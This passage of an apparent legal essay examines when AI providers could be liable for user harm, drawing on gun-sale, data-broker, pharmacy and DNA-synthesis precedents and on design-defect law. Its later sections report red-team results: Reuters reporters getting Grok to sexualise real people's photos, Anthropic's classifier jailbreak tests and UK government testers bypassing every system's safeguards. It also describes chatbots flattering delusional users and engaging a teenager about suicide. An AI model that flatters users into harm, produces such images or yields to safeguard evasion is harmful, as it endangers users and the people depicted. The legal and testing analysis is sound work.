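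In *Delana v. CED Sales, Inc* (2016), decided by the Supreme Court of Missouri, the seller did not need to ask the customer anything because her mother had already warned him. Janet Delana telephoned a gun shop in June 2012 and begged the manager not to sell a gun to her daughter, Colby Weathers. She said that Weathers was severely mentally ill, had bought a gun there the month before and had then tried to kill herself. She gave him her daughter's full name, date of birth and social security number. Two days later the manager recognised Weathers and noticed that she seemed nervous and in a hurry. He still sold her a gun and ammunition, and within an hour she had shot and killed her father.

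The federal statute that protects gun companies blocked Delana's ordinary negligence claim, but it has an exception for negligent entrustment. The Supreme Court of Missouri held that state law allows such a claim against a seller and sent the case back for trial. Weathers had passed the legally required background check, and the shop's owner had trained his staff never to refuse a customer who passed, but the check did not excuse the shop from acting on what it had learned by telephone.

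Two older Missouri cases that the court discussed show how much a seller's liability depends on the particular buyer. In 1920 an appeals court held a seller liable for selling dangerous fireworks to two young children. In 1959 the state's highest court found no negligence in selling a boy a small amount of gasoline, because nothing suggested that he would do anything dangerous with it.

General knowledge about buyers has not been enough to make a seller liable for negligent entrustment. In *Soto v. Bushmaster Firearms Int'l, LLC* (Supreme Court of Connecticut, 2019), families of people killed at Sandy Hook Elementary School sued the companies that made and sold the gunman's rifle. His mother had bought it more than two years earlier, and the sellers had no reason to think that she would use it unsafely or share it with a dangerous son. The families argued that selling such a rifle to any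 civilian was negligent entrustment because the harm to society outweighed the benefit. The court refused to extend the doctrine that far, but it let a separate claim about the rifle's marketing proceed. According to Trial News, the court reasoned that a rule based on a whole category of likely killers, young men, would amount to banning the sale.

The *Soto Amicus Brief* (2017) urged the court to treat entrustment as ordinary negligence, without requiring specific knowledge of the buyer, and to weigh the probability and gravity of harm against the burden of precautions. If the court had agreed, AI claimants would have a much better precedent. As things stand, a provider that knows only that some users are fraudsters resembles Bushmaster, while one that ignores an email naming a dangerous user resembles the Missouri shop.

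### When the order itself is a warning

New Hampshire's highest court took a different approach in a case about personal information. In 1999 Liam Youens used the website Docusearch to find Amy Boyer, whom he was stalking. Over six weeks he bought her social security number, home address and place of work for a little over $200, including the fee for a failed search for her date of birth. To get the work address, a subcontractor phoned Boyer, pretending to be someone else. In October Youens drove to the workplace, shot Boyer as she left, and killed himself.

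In *Remsburg v. Docusearch, Inc* (Dalianis, 2003), the court held that a broker owes reasonable care to the person whose details it sells. People generally have no duty to protect others from crimes committed by someone else, but the court applied an exception for those whose own conduct creates a special temptation and opportunity for such crimes. It found the risks foreseeable because stalkers were known to use investigators to trace their victims, and thieves could use a social security number to impersonate its owner. Dalianis added that the duty applied especially where the broker knew neither the client nor his purpose. The court was answering questions from a federal judge, so it decided only whether the duty existed and left the company's liability for trial.

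*Remsburg* goes further than section 390 because the broker's duty did not depend on any warning sign about Youens himself. The order was enough, since it named a woman who had not agreed to be found. The facts also show the limits of an identity check. Youens gave his name, his New Hampshire address and a telephone number, and paid by credit card, so Docusearch knew fairly well who he was but had no idea why he wanted the information. A useful check would have meant asking him his purpose, or asking Boyer whether she wanted him to find her.

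Privacy International's *New Hampshire Supreme Court rules information brokers liable for harms* credits the ruling with leading investigators to regulate themselves more carefully.

*Scott v. Amazon.com, Inc*, decided by the Washington Supreme Court on February 19, 2026, concerned four people aged between 17 and 27 who died by suicide after buying high-purity sodium nitrite on Amazon. Their families alleged that the product had no household use at that strength, and that bereaved parents had been warning the company since 2018. Amazon kept selling it to anyone, without an age check, and deleted reviews from grieving relatives. The families also alleged that Amazon's recommendation system directed buyers to other products useful for suicide.

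The Washington Supreme Court reversed a lower appeal court, which had thrown the case out on the ground that suicide is a voluntary act that breaks the causal link. The Supreme Court held that suicide does not automatically break that link, that Amazon owed its buyers reasonable care as a seller, and that a jury should decide whether these deaths were a foreseeable result of the sales. Amazon objected that nobody could say how much misuse obliges a shop to stop selling a well-made product. That is a fair question, and the court left it open, answering only that Amazon was exaggerating what a ruling at such an early stage decides.

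Justice Mungia's concurring opinion, unlike the majority's, relied on negligent entrustment. He would apply section 390 to online shops even though they never see the customer. In his view, the seller need only have reason to know that the buyer is vulnerable. He could infer that from the purchase because, on the facts alleged, an ordinary household had no other reason to buy the chemical. A request to a chatbot seldom supports such an inference.

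Reed Smith's *Scott If That Isn't Superseding Cause Then We Don't Know What Is* argues that the four had researched and planned their deaths, so their own decisions should have ended the case. That argument is less convincing given the allegation that one of them called the police in their last hours and begged for help. EPIC's *Washington Supreme Court Allows "Suicide Kit" Lawsuit Against Amazon to Proceed* (2026) describes the privacy group's argument in the case that Amazon's extensive tracking of shoppers contradicted its claim that it could not tell who was vulnerable. The same reasoning could apply to any company that keeps detailed records of its users. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, has since revived a similar suit in *McCarthy v. Amazon.com, Inc*, citing *Scott*.

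But *Scott* doesn't require sellers to vet buyers. Amazon could have limited sales to laboratories and food businesses, or stopped selling the product, as eBay and Etsy allegedly had by 2020. Either step would have protected a vulnerable buyer without requiring Amazon to assess her state of mind.

### Pharmacists and suspicious prescriptions

Pharmacists have a duty to check prescriptions for controlled drugs. Federal rules put the main responsibility for a proper prescription on the prescriber, but they give the pharmacist what FDA Law Blog's *Prescribing Red Flags* describes as a corresponding responsibility to make sure that it has a legitimate medical purpose. Red flags include a doctor who prescribes the same drug in the same quantity to a great many patients, and a combination of drugs that people who misuse them often seek.

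In April 2025 Walgreens settled federal allegations that it had ignored such signs. The government alleged that the chain knowingly filled millions of unlawful prescriptions between 2012 and 2023 (U.S. Department of Justice, *Walgreens Agrees to Pay Up to $350 Million*). It also accused the company of rushing its pharmacists, withholding internal data about prescribers and stopping pharmacists from warning one another. Walgreens agreed to confirm that prescriptions are valid before dispensing controlled drugs and to block prescribers it learns are writing illegitimate ones. No court ruled on the allegations, and the company told Michigan Public (2025) that it admitted no liability and strongly disagreed with the government's legal theory.

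If the allegations are right, a large company with trained professionals and a legal duty to check still let millions of bad orders through because checking slowed sales. An AI provider would face the same commercial pressure with far less information, since it has only what the user chooses to type, not a document from a licensed doctor as a pharmacist does.

Private claims against pharmacies have had mixed results. A federal jury found CVS, Walgreens and Walmart liable to two Ohio counties for creating a public nuisance, a wrong against the community at large. The Ohio Supreme Court later held that the state's product liability statute had abolished such claims, according to Court News Ohio. The December 2024 ruling put a $650 million judgment at risk, *Ohio Supreme Court says counties can't sue pharmacy chains* reports (Smyth, 2024). It concerned the type of claim, so it did not change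 the pharmacist's duty under the drug rules.

### Identity checks at banks and gun shops

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress required banks to identify their customers. Before opening an account, a bank must collect the customer's name, date of birth, address and an identification number, and it must then verify the customer's identity. Banks must also watch for suspicious transactions and report them to the government. Fraud victims who sued banks for breaking these rules have mostly lost, because courts have held that banks owe these duties to the government.

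A bank account, unlike high-purity sodium nitrite, is a general-purpose service that nearly every adult needs, so banks give advocates of identity checks on chatbots their best example of mass screening. The banks' record is not encouraging. In 2011 the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime estimated that authorities seized or froze less than 1% of the world's criminal money. In 2024 TD Bank pleaded guilty to money-laundering offences and agreed to pay about $3 billion, after criminals moved hundreds of millions of dollars through its accounts. Neither figure measures how many criminals the rules deter, and a verified name helps the police once they have a suspect.

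Licensed gun dealers must check a buyer against federal records of people who may not own a gun, such as those with a felony conviction. The Brady Act introduced the requirement in 1994, and the FBI has run an instant computer check since 1998. The check can only find what is in the records, so it missed Weathers, whose mother knew more about her than the records showed. If the FBI doesn't answer within three business days, the dealer can usually go ahead with the sale, which is how the man who killed nine people at a Charleston church in 2015 got his pistol. Federal law exempts private sellers from the requirement.

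In a 2000 study of the Brady Act's early effect, the economists Jens Ludwig and Philip Cook compared 32 states where the act had brought in new checks and waiting periods with 18 states that already had similar rules. Homicide rates did not differ detectably between the two groups, but gun suicides fell among people aged 55 and over. The unregulated private market may explain the homicide result, and the waiting period may have done more than the check to prevent suicides.

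### Synthetic DNA

Makers of synthetic DNA are the closest parallel to providers of the riskiest AI capabilities. A laboratory sends the company a genetic sequence, and the company makes and ships the molecule. Almost all orders are for harmless research, but a few sequences could help someone build a dangerous virus. A careful supplier therefore checks each order against a list of sequences of concern and assesses whether the customer is legitimate.

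For years these checks were voluntary and easy to evade. In 2023 researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, including the biologist Kevin Esvelt, tested 38 suppliers by ordering disguised pieces of the 1918 influenza virus, and 36 filled the orders. Buyers and regulators could evidently learn little from a supplier's screening policy about whether its screening would catch someone trying to evade it.

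US policy has since become stricter in stages. In April 2024 a White House framework required recipients of federal life-science research funding to buy from suppliers that screen. An executive order of May 2025 required agencies to revise or replace that framework (ASPR, *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*). In June 2026 an open letter published by GEN (2026) called for mandatory screening.

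The replacement came on November 5, 2026. Federally funded researchers will have to buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from government-approved suppliers, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by *Science*. The suppliers must verify who their customers are and screen their orders. The policy takes effect in phases over 340 days.

Esvelt welcomed the policy but criticised its vague wording and its exemption for very short sequences. Another biosecurity expert, Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University, pointed out that the policy doesn't cover machines already in use or other ways of altering DNA. According to 王, the government also assigned the National Institute of Standards and Technology to enforce the policy without giving it enough money.

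The policy's largest gap is that it doesn't cover buyers without federal money. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* argues that only Congress can extend it to them. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, is more hopeful about the policy's reach, because foreign suppliers that want American customers may adopt the US standard anyway. She also notes that the industry supports binding rules, perhaps because careful suppliers lose business to careless ones.

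The funder Sentinel Bio's targets for 2030 show how much remains to be done. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) calls for more than 80% of companies to screen both orders and customers, and for 90% of them to recognise sequences of concern in realistic tests. It also calls for access to stay cheap and easy for legitimate customers, which debates about vetting tend to neglect.

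### What carries over to AI

In most of these examples, the product or service was narrow and the possible harm was severe. The seller could see a sign of danger in the buyer or the order, and could check it without great expense. The main exception is banks, whose services are broad, and it took an Act of Congress to make them check their customers. AI tools differ widely on all four points.

| Condition | Chatbot open to anyone | Voice-cloning service | Specialised biology or hacking capability |
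|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow product | No: it drafts letters, recipes and code | Largely: it copies voices, for narrators and patients as well as fraudsters | Yes, if the provider can separate it from the general model |
| Severe harm | Rare for each user, but occasionally fatal | Mostly stolen money and distress | Potentially many deaths or failed public services |
| Sign visible at the sale | Hardly ever: the user hasn't asked for anything yet | Often: the customer uploads somebody's voice | Often: the applicant's employer and project |
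| Cheap and useful check | Cheap for each user, but it reveals little about purpose | Yes: the speaker can record a sentence of consent | Yes: applicants are few and institutions can vouch for them |

The voice-cloning service resembles Docusearch because a recording of a stranger's voice, like an order for Amy Boyer's address, identifies someone who may not have agreed. The provider can ask that person to read out a random sentence before it copies the voice, without having to investigate the customer. A claimant who lost only money would still struggle to win a negligence claim.

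A specialised capability is closer to synthetic DNA. But a DNA supplier can examine the sequence before shipping it, while a question about a virus or a software flaw may look the same from a defender and an attacker. The applicant's background is therefore more informative, which is a reason to release such a tool to known specialists first, as Anthropic did with its model for finding software flaws.

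With an open chatbot, any useful warning sign usually appears only in the conversation itself, after the user already has access. The sales precedents are therefore less useful here than the law on how a company must respond to what it learns about a user.

### The case for extending vetting

The best argument for vetting comes from Volokh's account of negligence law in *Tort Law vs. Privacy*, though he is wary of vetting himself. Many courts use Judge Learned Hand's formula, under which leaving out a precaution is negligent if B < P × L, where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability that it would prevent the harm, and L is the size of that harm. When technology makes a check cheaper or more effective, a company that used to be careful can become negligent without changing anything. Volokh gives the example of employers' checks on employees. In 1968 a New York court thought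 that a wider search into an employee's past would burden business unfairly, but by 1986 an Illinois court saw no evidence that checking truck drivers' criminal records cost too much.

Suppose that one in 1,000 applicants for a hacking tool would use it to do $10 million of damage, and that checking employers and references would stop a quarter of these attackers. P is then 0.00025 per applicant, and P × L is $2,500. A provider that refused to spend $100 on the check would have a hard time defending itself. These figures are invented, but even if the risk were a tenth as large, P × L would be $250, which is still more than the check costs.

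Supporters can add that an AI provider is better placed than most sellers to check its customers, because it already has an account for each user and often a payment card, and it can automate much of the work. *Remsburg* shows that a court can impose a duty of care before any particular customer has given cause for alarm. *Scott* shows that repeated notice of one kind of misuse can count against a seller that doesn't change its practices. The check doesn't have to be perfect, since gun dealers must check buyers even though some dangerous ones pass.

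### The case against

The same formula gives a different result for a general chatbot. Suppose one new user in 100,000 intends to cause serious harm, averaging $100,000, and an identity check would stop one in ten of those users. P × L is then ten cents per new user, which is less than almost any check would cost. Supporters of identity checks could reply that a chatbot might help someone cause a catastrophe, and a large enough L would reverse the result. But if the danger lies in a few capabilities, the provider can block those or limit them to users who pass a check, without checking everyone else.

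The burden of checking also falls on users. Millions of people would have to hand over identity documents to ask about a rash, a divorce or their sexuality, and some would decide not to ask. Volokh points out that the government can easily obtain private records. A jury sees the injured claimant and may give little thought to the privacy of users who are not in court. Volokh collects decisions in which courts relied on privacy to limit duties to investigate, including a bank's duty to look into its customers' transactions. He also considers the argument that legislatures are better than courts at drawing precise lines and at weighing values that have no common measure, such as safety and privacy.

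Above all, the check has to reveal something useful. Youens bought under his own name and Weathers passed her background check, so more identity checking would have saved neither Boyer nor Weathers's father. Asking about the particular purchase, or acting on a warning the seller had already received, would have helped. An employer or a laboratory can answer such a question about a specialised tool, but nobody can answer it at sign-up for a chatbot that might be used for anything, and often the user doesn't yet know what he will ask.

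A court that required AI providers to vet every user would also go well beyond what US policy demands of more dangerous trades. As of December 2026, a privately funded buyer can still order synthetic DNA from a supplier that has no federal duty to check who the buyer is.

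## When is a tool's design defective?

A victim who can't show that the provider should have turned the user away may still have a claim over the tool's design. Under product liability law, a company that sells something with a dangerously bad design can be liable even if it chose its customers carefully. But this law applies only to products, and it isn't obvious that a chatbot is one.

### Product or service

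For a long time courts had little need to define "product" because the word covered physical objects. Intangible help, such as legal advice, was a service, and its provider was liable only for carelessness. Geistfeld told Consumer Finance Monitor that New York's highest court noticed only a few years ago that it had applied product liability for decades without defining the word. The 1998 restatement left the treatment of software to later courts because its drafters found too few cases to write a rule.

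In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), the Ninth Circuit held that product liability covered a book as an object but not the ideas in it. The plaintiffs were two people who had relied on an encyclopedia of mushrooms, eaten what they picked and become so ill that both needed liver transplants. The court treated aeronautical charts differently because pilots use them as instruments, like a compass. It also suggested that software might be a product if it fails to do what its makers designed it to do. A forager poisoned after using an AI-generated mushroom chart would argue that the image generator is like an aeronautical chart, while the provider would argue that it is like the encyclopedia.

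Courts in the social media cases drew a similar distinction. Product liability may apply to a complaint about how a platform delivers posts, for example through endless scrolling, but not to one about what a post says. In 2023 a federal judge in California let product liability claims proceed, reasoning that some alleged defects in social media features resembled defects in tangible things. California's state courts have been less willing to allow such claims. In March 2026 a state court jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing addictive features, but SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* points out that the court in that case would not extend product liability to social media.

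The split works tolerably well for a platform that shows people other people's posts, but badly for a chatbot because, as Geistfeld told Consumer Finance Monitor, an AI model only ever provides information. If information is always a service, no AI output can be a defective product. He thinks courts need a theory of which kinds of information count as products.

Suppose a chatbot agrees with everything a delusional user tells it. Each reply is content, but nobody at the company wrote it. The developer trained the model in a way that made agreement likely, perhaps because users rated agreeable answers higher. A complaint about a single reply resembles a complaint about what a book says. The tendency to agree looks more like a product defect, such as a car pulling to the left.

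### What the *Garcia* ruling decided

The only well-known ruling on whether a chatbot app can be a product is Judge Conway's May 2025 decision in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case about a 14-year-old who died by suicide. His mother, Megan Garcia, told a Senate subcommittee that the app had no mechanism to protect him or notify an adult, and she attached the judge's order to her statement (Garcia, 2025, *Testimony of Megan Garcia*).

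Florida follows section 402A of the Second Restatement, which lists a car, a water heater and a chair as examples of products but doesn't define "product". Judge Conway therefore looked at other cases. In one, a Lyft driver had hit someone, and a Florida trial court treated Lyft's app as a product because the claimant blamed the collision on the app distracting the driver, not on the ideas expressed in the app.

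Garcia made both kinds of allegation. She objected to what the chatbot's characters said to her son about sex and suicide. She also objected that the app did not confirm users' ages, lacked a way to report problems, gave its characters human mannerisms and did not let users exclude indecent content. Judge Conway held that the app was a product as far as the claims arose from defects in the app, but not as far as they arose from ideas or expressions within it.

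She reasoned that the harmful conversations were "only possible because of the alleged design defects". Taken literally, that reasoning would eliminate the distinction, because every harmful sentence from a chatbot depends on some choice about training or filtering. Under a narrower test, the claimant would have to describe the missing feature without relying on what the chatbot said. An age check or a reporting button would pass that test. A filter for conversations about suicide is harder to classify, since it has to read the words to work.

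Judge Conway also found that the company owed a duty of care. She saw no authority for Garcia's argument that control over the app gave the company a special relationship with her son. But she applied *McCain*, the Florida decision on foreseeable zones of risk, and held that the defendants had created a foreseeable risk by releasing the app and were in a position to control that risk. Joshi needs a court to extend that reasoning to strangers.

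Judge Conway ruled on the pleadings alone, and no jury considered whether the app was defective or whether it caused the death. The judge also let product liability claims proceed against Google as the alleged maker of a component (Rinkerman, 2026, *Allegedly Injurious Chatbot Output In Civil And Criminal Contexts*). According to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026), the court dismissed the case after the parties agreed to settle, and gave them 90 days to finalise the settlement or reopen the case. *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the agreement in principle covered several families' lawsuits.

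The judge answered the product question for part of the complaint, but a single trial judge's answer at the pleading stage doesn't bind other judges or establish a trend. Two legal commentaries therefore don't describe the ruling quite correctly. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* treats it as confirmation that courts are extending the design-based approach from social media to AI, while Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* says the claims went ahead with the product question still open.

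California courts may be the next to decide when a tool's design is defective. National Law Review reports that in February 2026 the San Francisco Superior Court coordinated twelve cases over psychological harm allegedly linked to ChatGPT. The claimants object to ChatGPT's "sycophantic design" (its tendency to flatter and agree), missing safety features and hurried testing.

### How courts test a design

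Once a claimant has established that the tool is a product, she must show that its design was defective. Under section 2(b) of the 1998 restatement, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced or avoided the foreseeable risks of harm, and omitting that alternative made the product not reasonably safe.

Under the risk-utility test, a court compares the product as sold with an alternative design. It considers how likely and how serious the harm was, what the alternative would have cost, and how much performance or choice users would have lost. It also considers what consumers expected of the product and the instructions and warnings that came with it. The test resembles Learned Hand's formula for negligence, except that the precaution has to be a change to the product.

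The claimant needs a safer version that still does nearly everything lawful users want, such as an image generator that draws people but won't undress a real person in a photograph. A generator that won't draw people at all isn't a reasonable alternative, just as a knife that can't cut isn't, because nobody would want it. The claimant usually needs an expert to explain how the company could have built the safer version.

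Under the commentary to section 2(b), a court can find a product's design defective without proof of a safer alternative design if the product is so dangerous and so useless that it should not be sold at all. The commentary's example is a toy gun that shoots hard pellets. An app that only removes clothes from photographs of real people would be a strong candidate for this exception, but a general-purpose generator is far too useful to qualify.

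Under the older consumer-expectations test, a design is defective if it makes the product more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. Florida's Supreme Court kept that test in *Aubin v. Union Carbide* (2015) and held that claimants may offer proof of an alternative design but don't have to. California uses both tests. Under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), once the claimant shows that the design caused her injury, the manufacturer must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. A later California decision limited the consumer test to products whose safety ordinary people can judge from everyday experience.

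That restriction matters for AI. An ordinary parent can say that a companion app for teenagers shouldn't encourage self-harm, but few people have a settled expectation about how often a language model should resist a disguised request for malicious code. The consumer test also fits poorly for someone like the woman in the holiday picture, who wasn't a consumer of the tool. The risk-utility test suits her better because it weighs harm to bystanders directly.

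Misuse doesn't automatically defeat a design claim under either test. A company must consider the kinds of misuse it could reasonably foresee, but not every conceivable abuse. For example, a chair manufacturer has to expect people to stand on its chairs to change light bulbs, but doesn't have to build a chair that can survive being thrown off a roof. Geistfeld told Consumer Finance Monitor that some bad actor will foreseeably ask a model how to build a bioweapon, so "of course" the model should have a filter. In his view, a provider needs to anticipate general patterns of risk, not exactly how a particular case will unfold.

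### A phone and a speed filter

Courts can treat misuse that hurts a third person very differently, as two cases about distracted or reckless drivers show. In *Modisette v. Apple*, the California case about the driver using FaceTime, the parents' strict liability claim failed because the link between the design and the crash was too weak. The driver chose to use FaceTime in a moving car and then failed to watch the road. The same weak link had counted against the parents' negligence claim.

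*Maynard v. Snapchat* (2022) concerned Snapchat's Speed Filter, which printed a user's speed on a photograph or video. A young driver in Georgia was allegedly using it when she drove at over 100 miles an hour and hit Wentworth Maynard's car, causing him severe brain injuries. An appeal court ruled that a manufacturer has no duty to design against somebody else's deliberate misuse, but Georgia's Supreme Court reversed. It held that manufacturers must take reasonable care in choosing between designs to reduce foreseeable risks, and that state law contains no blanket exception for intentional misuse by third parties. Courts can consider who used the product, and how, in deciding whether the risk was foreseeable. The Supreme Court sent the case back for a ruling on causation.

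The products differ, as do the states' laws. FaceTime worked the same way in a car as anywhere else, and it didn't encourage driving. The Speed Filter gave some users a reason to drive faster, because a higher displayed speed made a better picture. Snapchat could also have removed or capped the filter without affecting the rest of the app, whereas Apple would have had to find a way to distinguish drivers from passengers.

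Most of what a general chatbot does is closer to FaceTime. A provider doesn't make fraud especially attractive by offering a tool that writes emails. But a feature that the provider adds or promotes because it produces risky material is closer to the Speed Filter, and the claimant can point to the same tool without that feature as an obvious alternative design.

### Sexual images of real people made with Grok

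Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, became the best-known example of such a feature in the winter of 2025–26. *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that Musk's social network X built Grok's image editor into the site in late 2025. A stranger could take a photograph from someone's post, ask Grok to sexualise it and share the result there.

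The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, examined a random sample of 20,000 of about 4.6 million Grok images. It estimated that users created and posted about 3 million sexualised images on X between December 29 and January 8, including some 23,000 that appeared to show children (Silverman, 2026, *Elon Musk's SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images*). The total is an extrapolation, and an image alone doesn't show whether an adult in it consented. But even if only a small fraction showed real people who had not consented, the misuse was foreseeable within days.

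Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, sued xAI in New York in mid-January 2026 over sexual images of her, but did not sue the people who typed the requests. Delouya and Gold, in *Mother of Elon Musk's son sues his xAI over AI-deepfake images*, report that she sued after the company confirmed that Grok would stop editing pictures on X to show real people in revealing clothing. Stone (2026), in *How Will Courts Address Potential Liability Against AI Companies?*, lists design defect, manufacturing defect, failure to warn, negligence and public nuisance among her claims.

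Plaintiffs in a proposed class action in California allege similar defects on behalf of everyone whom Grok sexualised without consent (Bloomberg Government's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit*). Much of the early dispute has been over where these cases should be heard. xAI sued St. Clair in Texas, alleging that she broke its terms of service by suing in New York (Law360's *X.AI Says Suit Against Mother Of Musk's Child Should Go On*). A federal judge refused to pause the class action or move it to Texas (Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*).

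Section 2(b) would require these women to identify what xAI should have built instead. Oregon has supplied a list in a separate suit. Silverman reports that the state alleges Grok lacked adequate testing by simulated attackers before release, filters on requests and outputs, independent evaluations, and effective monitoring of how users got round its limits. Oregon calls these protections standard in the industry. It also objects to "Spicy" mode, which turned images into sexualised video clips and which the state sees as a way to attract users.

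Reuters provided some evidence on whether a safer design was practicable. In January 2026, after xAI had announced its new limits, Reuters reporters gave Grok ordinary photographs of themselves and one another and asked for sexualised versions, often adding that the person had not consented. Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests in a first round and 29 of 43 in a second. Rival chatbots from OpenAI, Google and Meta refused the same or nearly the same requests. The test was small and the reporters chose the wording, but these three rivals are probably the best examples of a practicable alternative that a claimant could offer.

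| Possible design change | What it would prevent | What lawful users would lose | Sign that it was practicable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse to sexualise real people in photographs | Most of the images at issue | Some edits of their own pictures | X announced a limit of this kind on January 14, and competitors already refused |
| Check each finished image before showing it | Images that get past a check on the words | Some wrongly blocked art, medical pictures and beach scenes | The company says it now checks every output |
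| Let people lock their posts on X against editing | Edits made directly from those posts, but not from saved copies | Parodies and harmless edits of locked pictures | X runs both the network and the editor |
| Limit editing to paying users | Little, because a subscriber can make the same image | Editing by anyone who doesn't pay | X restricted some features this way, but Virginia says the abuse continued |

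If Grok were designed to refuse to sexualise real people, the company could still sell most of what it says it wanted to sell. That design would be close to the product Musk described on January 14, when he wrote that Grok's setting for adult content was supposed to allow partial nudity of imaginary adults, not real ones.

Under federal evidence rules, claimants can't use the January changes to prove that the earlier design was defective, because allowing that would discourage companies from making repairs. They can use the changes to prove that a safer design was feasible, but only if xAI disputes it. The company therefore has a reason not to dispute feasibility and to focus on the users instead. Its spokesperson told Newsweek that the people responsible had deliberately broken its terms and worked hard to get round its safeguards, and that it now has classifiers to screen every request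 and check every image. In July it sued one such user (Moon, 2026, *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes*). Under *Maynard*, a user's bad intentions would not end the case, and it takes little work to evade a safeguard that gives way to a plainly worded request.

St. Clair's type of injury is a bigger obstacle for her than the design test because, like the woman in the holiday picture, she describes humiliation and loss of privacy, not bodily harm. She also sues for intentional infliction of emotional distress and violation of statutory privacy rights. Those claims fit the harm better but may require her to prove more about what the company intended or did.

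### How regulators responded to Grok

Public authorities can act against a provider without proving a product defect. California's attorney general sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter in January under the state's laws on sexual images and unfair competition, and gave it five days to explain what it was doing (California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI*). A group of state attorneys general also wrote to the company. The Washington State Attorney General's Office acknowledged that xAI's first measures seemed to have reduced the volume of such images, but wanted proof that the measures would last. According to the North Carolina Department of Justice, the group demanded that xAI make Grok unable to produce the images, remove existing ones, act against the users who made them, and let people on X decide whether Grok may edit what they post.

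Baltimore sued in March under its consumer protection ordinance, seeking penalties and a court order (City of Baltimore, *Complaint*, 2026). Oregon and Virginia sued on November 23 under consumer protection statutes, alleging that the companies misled people about Grok's safeguards. Oregon's attorney general said the companies had treated the lack of safety measures as "a feature, not a bug" (Duncan, *Oregon Attorney General Rayfield and Virginia Attorney General Jay Jones Hold Grok*, 2026).

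A company can defeat a claim about misleading statements by promising less, but that wouldn't protect the people in photographs. So Oregon has added a claim that offering Grok without adequate safeguards was itself an unconscionable trade practice, which comes close to a design duty enforced by the state. Popular AI reports that Oregon law allows penalties of up to $25,000 for each wilful violation, ten times Virginia's limit, and that Oregon wants the court to count each misleading statement, omission or unconscionable tactic separately. An injunction might matter more, because it could specify what Grok must refuse to do.

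Oregon also points out that reports of suspected child exploitation from X and xAI rose from 116,850 in December to 220,234 in January. The increase is weaker evidence than it looks, because a company also files more reports when its detection improves.

Minnesota went further and passed a law against "nudify" tools, which xAI sued to block. Techdirt's *Judge To xAI* (2026), though unsympathetic to the company, argues that the law is seriously flawed because its wording covers much more than nudify apps. A judge asked why xAI had waited three months to sue if the matter was so urgent. Outside the United States, Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok in January 2026, and the British regulator Ofcom and the European Commission opened investigations into X.

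### Can a missing check on users be a design defect?

*Garcia* gives claimants some support for pleading that a tool is defective because it doesn't screen its users. Judge Conway included the failure to confirm ages among the app's alleged design defects. She also quoted another Florida judge's recommendation, in a case against the dating app Grindr, that treated the lack of age detection as a design choice. The parties ended that case before the recommendation could become a ruling. The Ninth Circuit rejected a similar claim in *Doe v. Grindr* (2025), but on Section 230 grounds, because the harm came through contact between users and not from text the app had written.

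An age check can plausibly count as part of an app's design because the company builds it into the code once and it works the same way for everyone. A claimant can compare the app with and without it, as she could compare a medicine bottle with and without a childproof cap. Asking applicants for references, or having an employee call their laboratory, is conduct, so it belongs in a negligence claim.

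Pleading an age check as a design feature doesn't prove that the check would have helped. Garcia told the senators that Character Technologies had marketed the app as safe for children aged 12 and over. If so, a perfect age check would have confirmed that her son was 14 and let him in. The check could have protected him only if the company had also made another change, such as raising the minimum age or giving teenagers a version that didn't offer romantic conversations. The claim about screening therefore depends on a claim about how the tool responds to users who pass the check.

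An identity check is a poor alternative design for the woman in the holiday picture, because her former partner would pass it. X limited image features for non-paying users, which gave the company a payment record for the people making edits. According to Virginia, this did not stop the abuse. Popular AI notes that a paywall changes who can ask for an edit, but the tool still needs rules for which edits to allow. Screening is a more promising alternative design where a capability is dangerous in some users' hands and valuable in others', and no filter can separate the good requests from the bad.

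### How well filters and refusals work

The strength of a claim about missing filters depends on how well the filters available to the company worked. Anthropic published one of the most detailed tests of such filters in early 2025. Its researchers trained classifiers, small models that sort text into permitted and forbidden kinds, to check both requests and outputs for help with weapons of mass destruction, mainly chemical ones. They made 10,000 automated attempts to get round a Claude model's safeguards, and the success rate was 86% without the classifiers and 4.4% with them.

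The classifiers also refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary requests, too small an increase for the researchers to be sure it was real, and added about 24% to computing costs. Suppose that one request in 10,000 is dangerous and that the test figures hold in practice. For every million requests, the classifiers would stop about 82 of the 100 dangerous ones and refuse about 3,800 harmless ones. Those refusals are well worth accepting if the dangerous requests seek help making a nerve agent, but not if they would produce only mildly offensive text.

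Anthropic then invited the public to try to beat the system. Of 339 participants, four got past all eight levels within a week. In January 2026 the company described a successor that refused only 0.05% of ordinary traffic and cost much less to run. So a provider that could reasonably have called a strong filter too expensive in 2024 would have found that harder to argue by 2026.

Independent tests also found that safeguards had improved but could still be bypassed. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported in December 2025 that it had found a way round the safeguards of every system it had tested. For requests about biological misuse, its experts needed about ten minutes with one model and more than seven hours with another released six months later. A safeguard that takes seven hours to bypass will stop most impulsive users, and section 2(b) requires a design that reduces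 the risk, not one that eliminates it. But a victim of an expert attacker will have trouble proving that the better safeguard would have stopped the attack.

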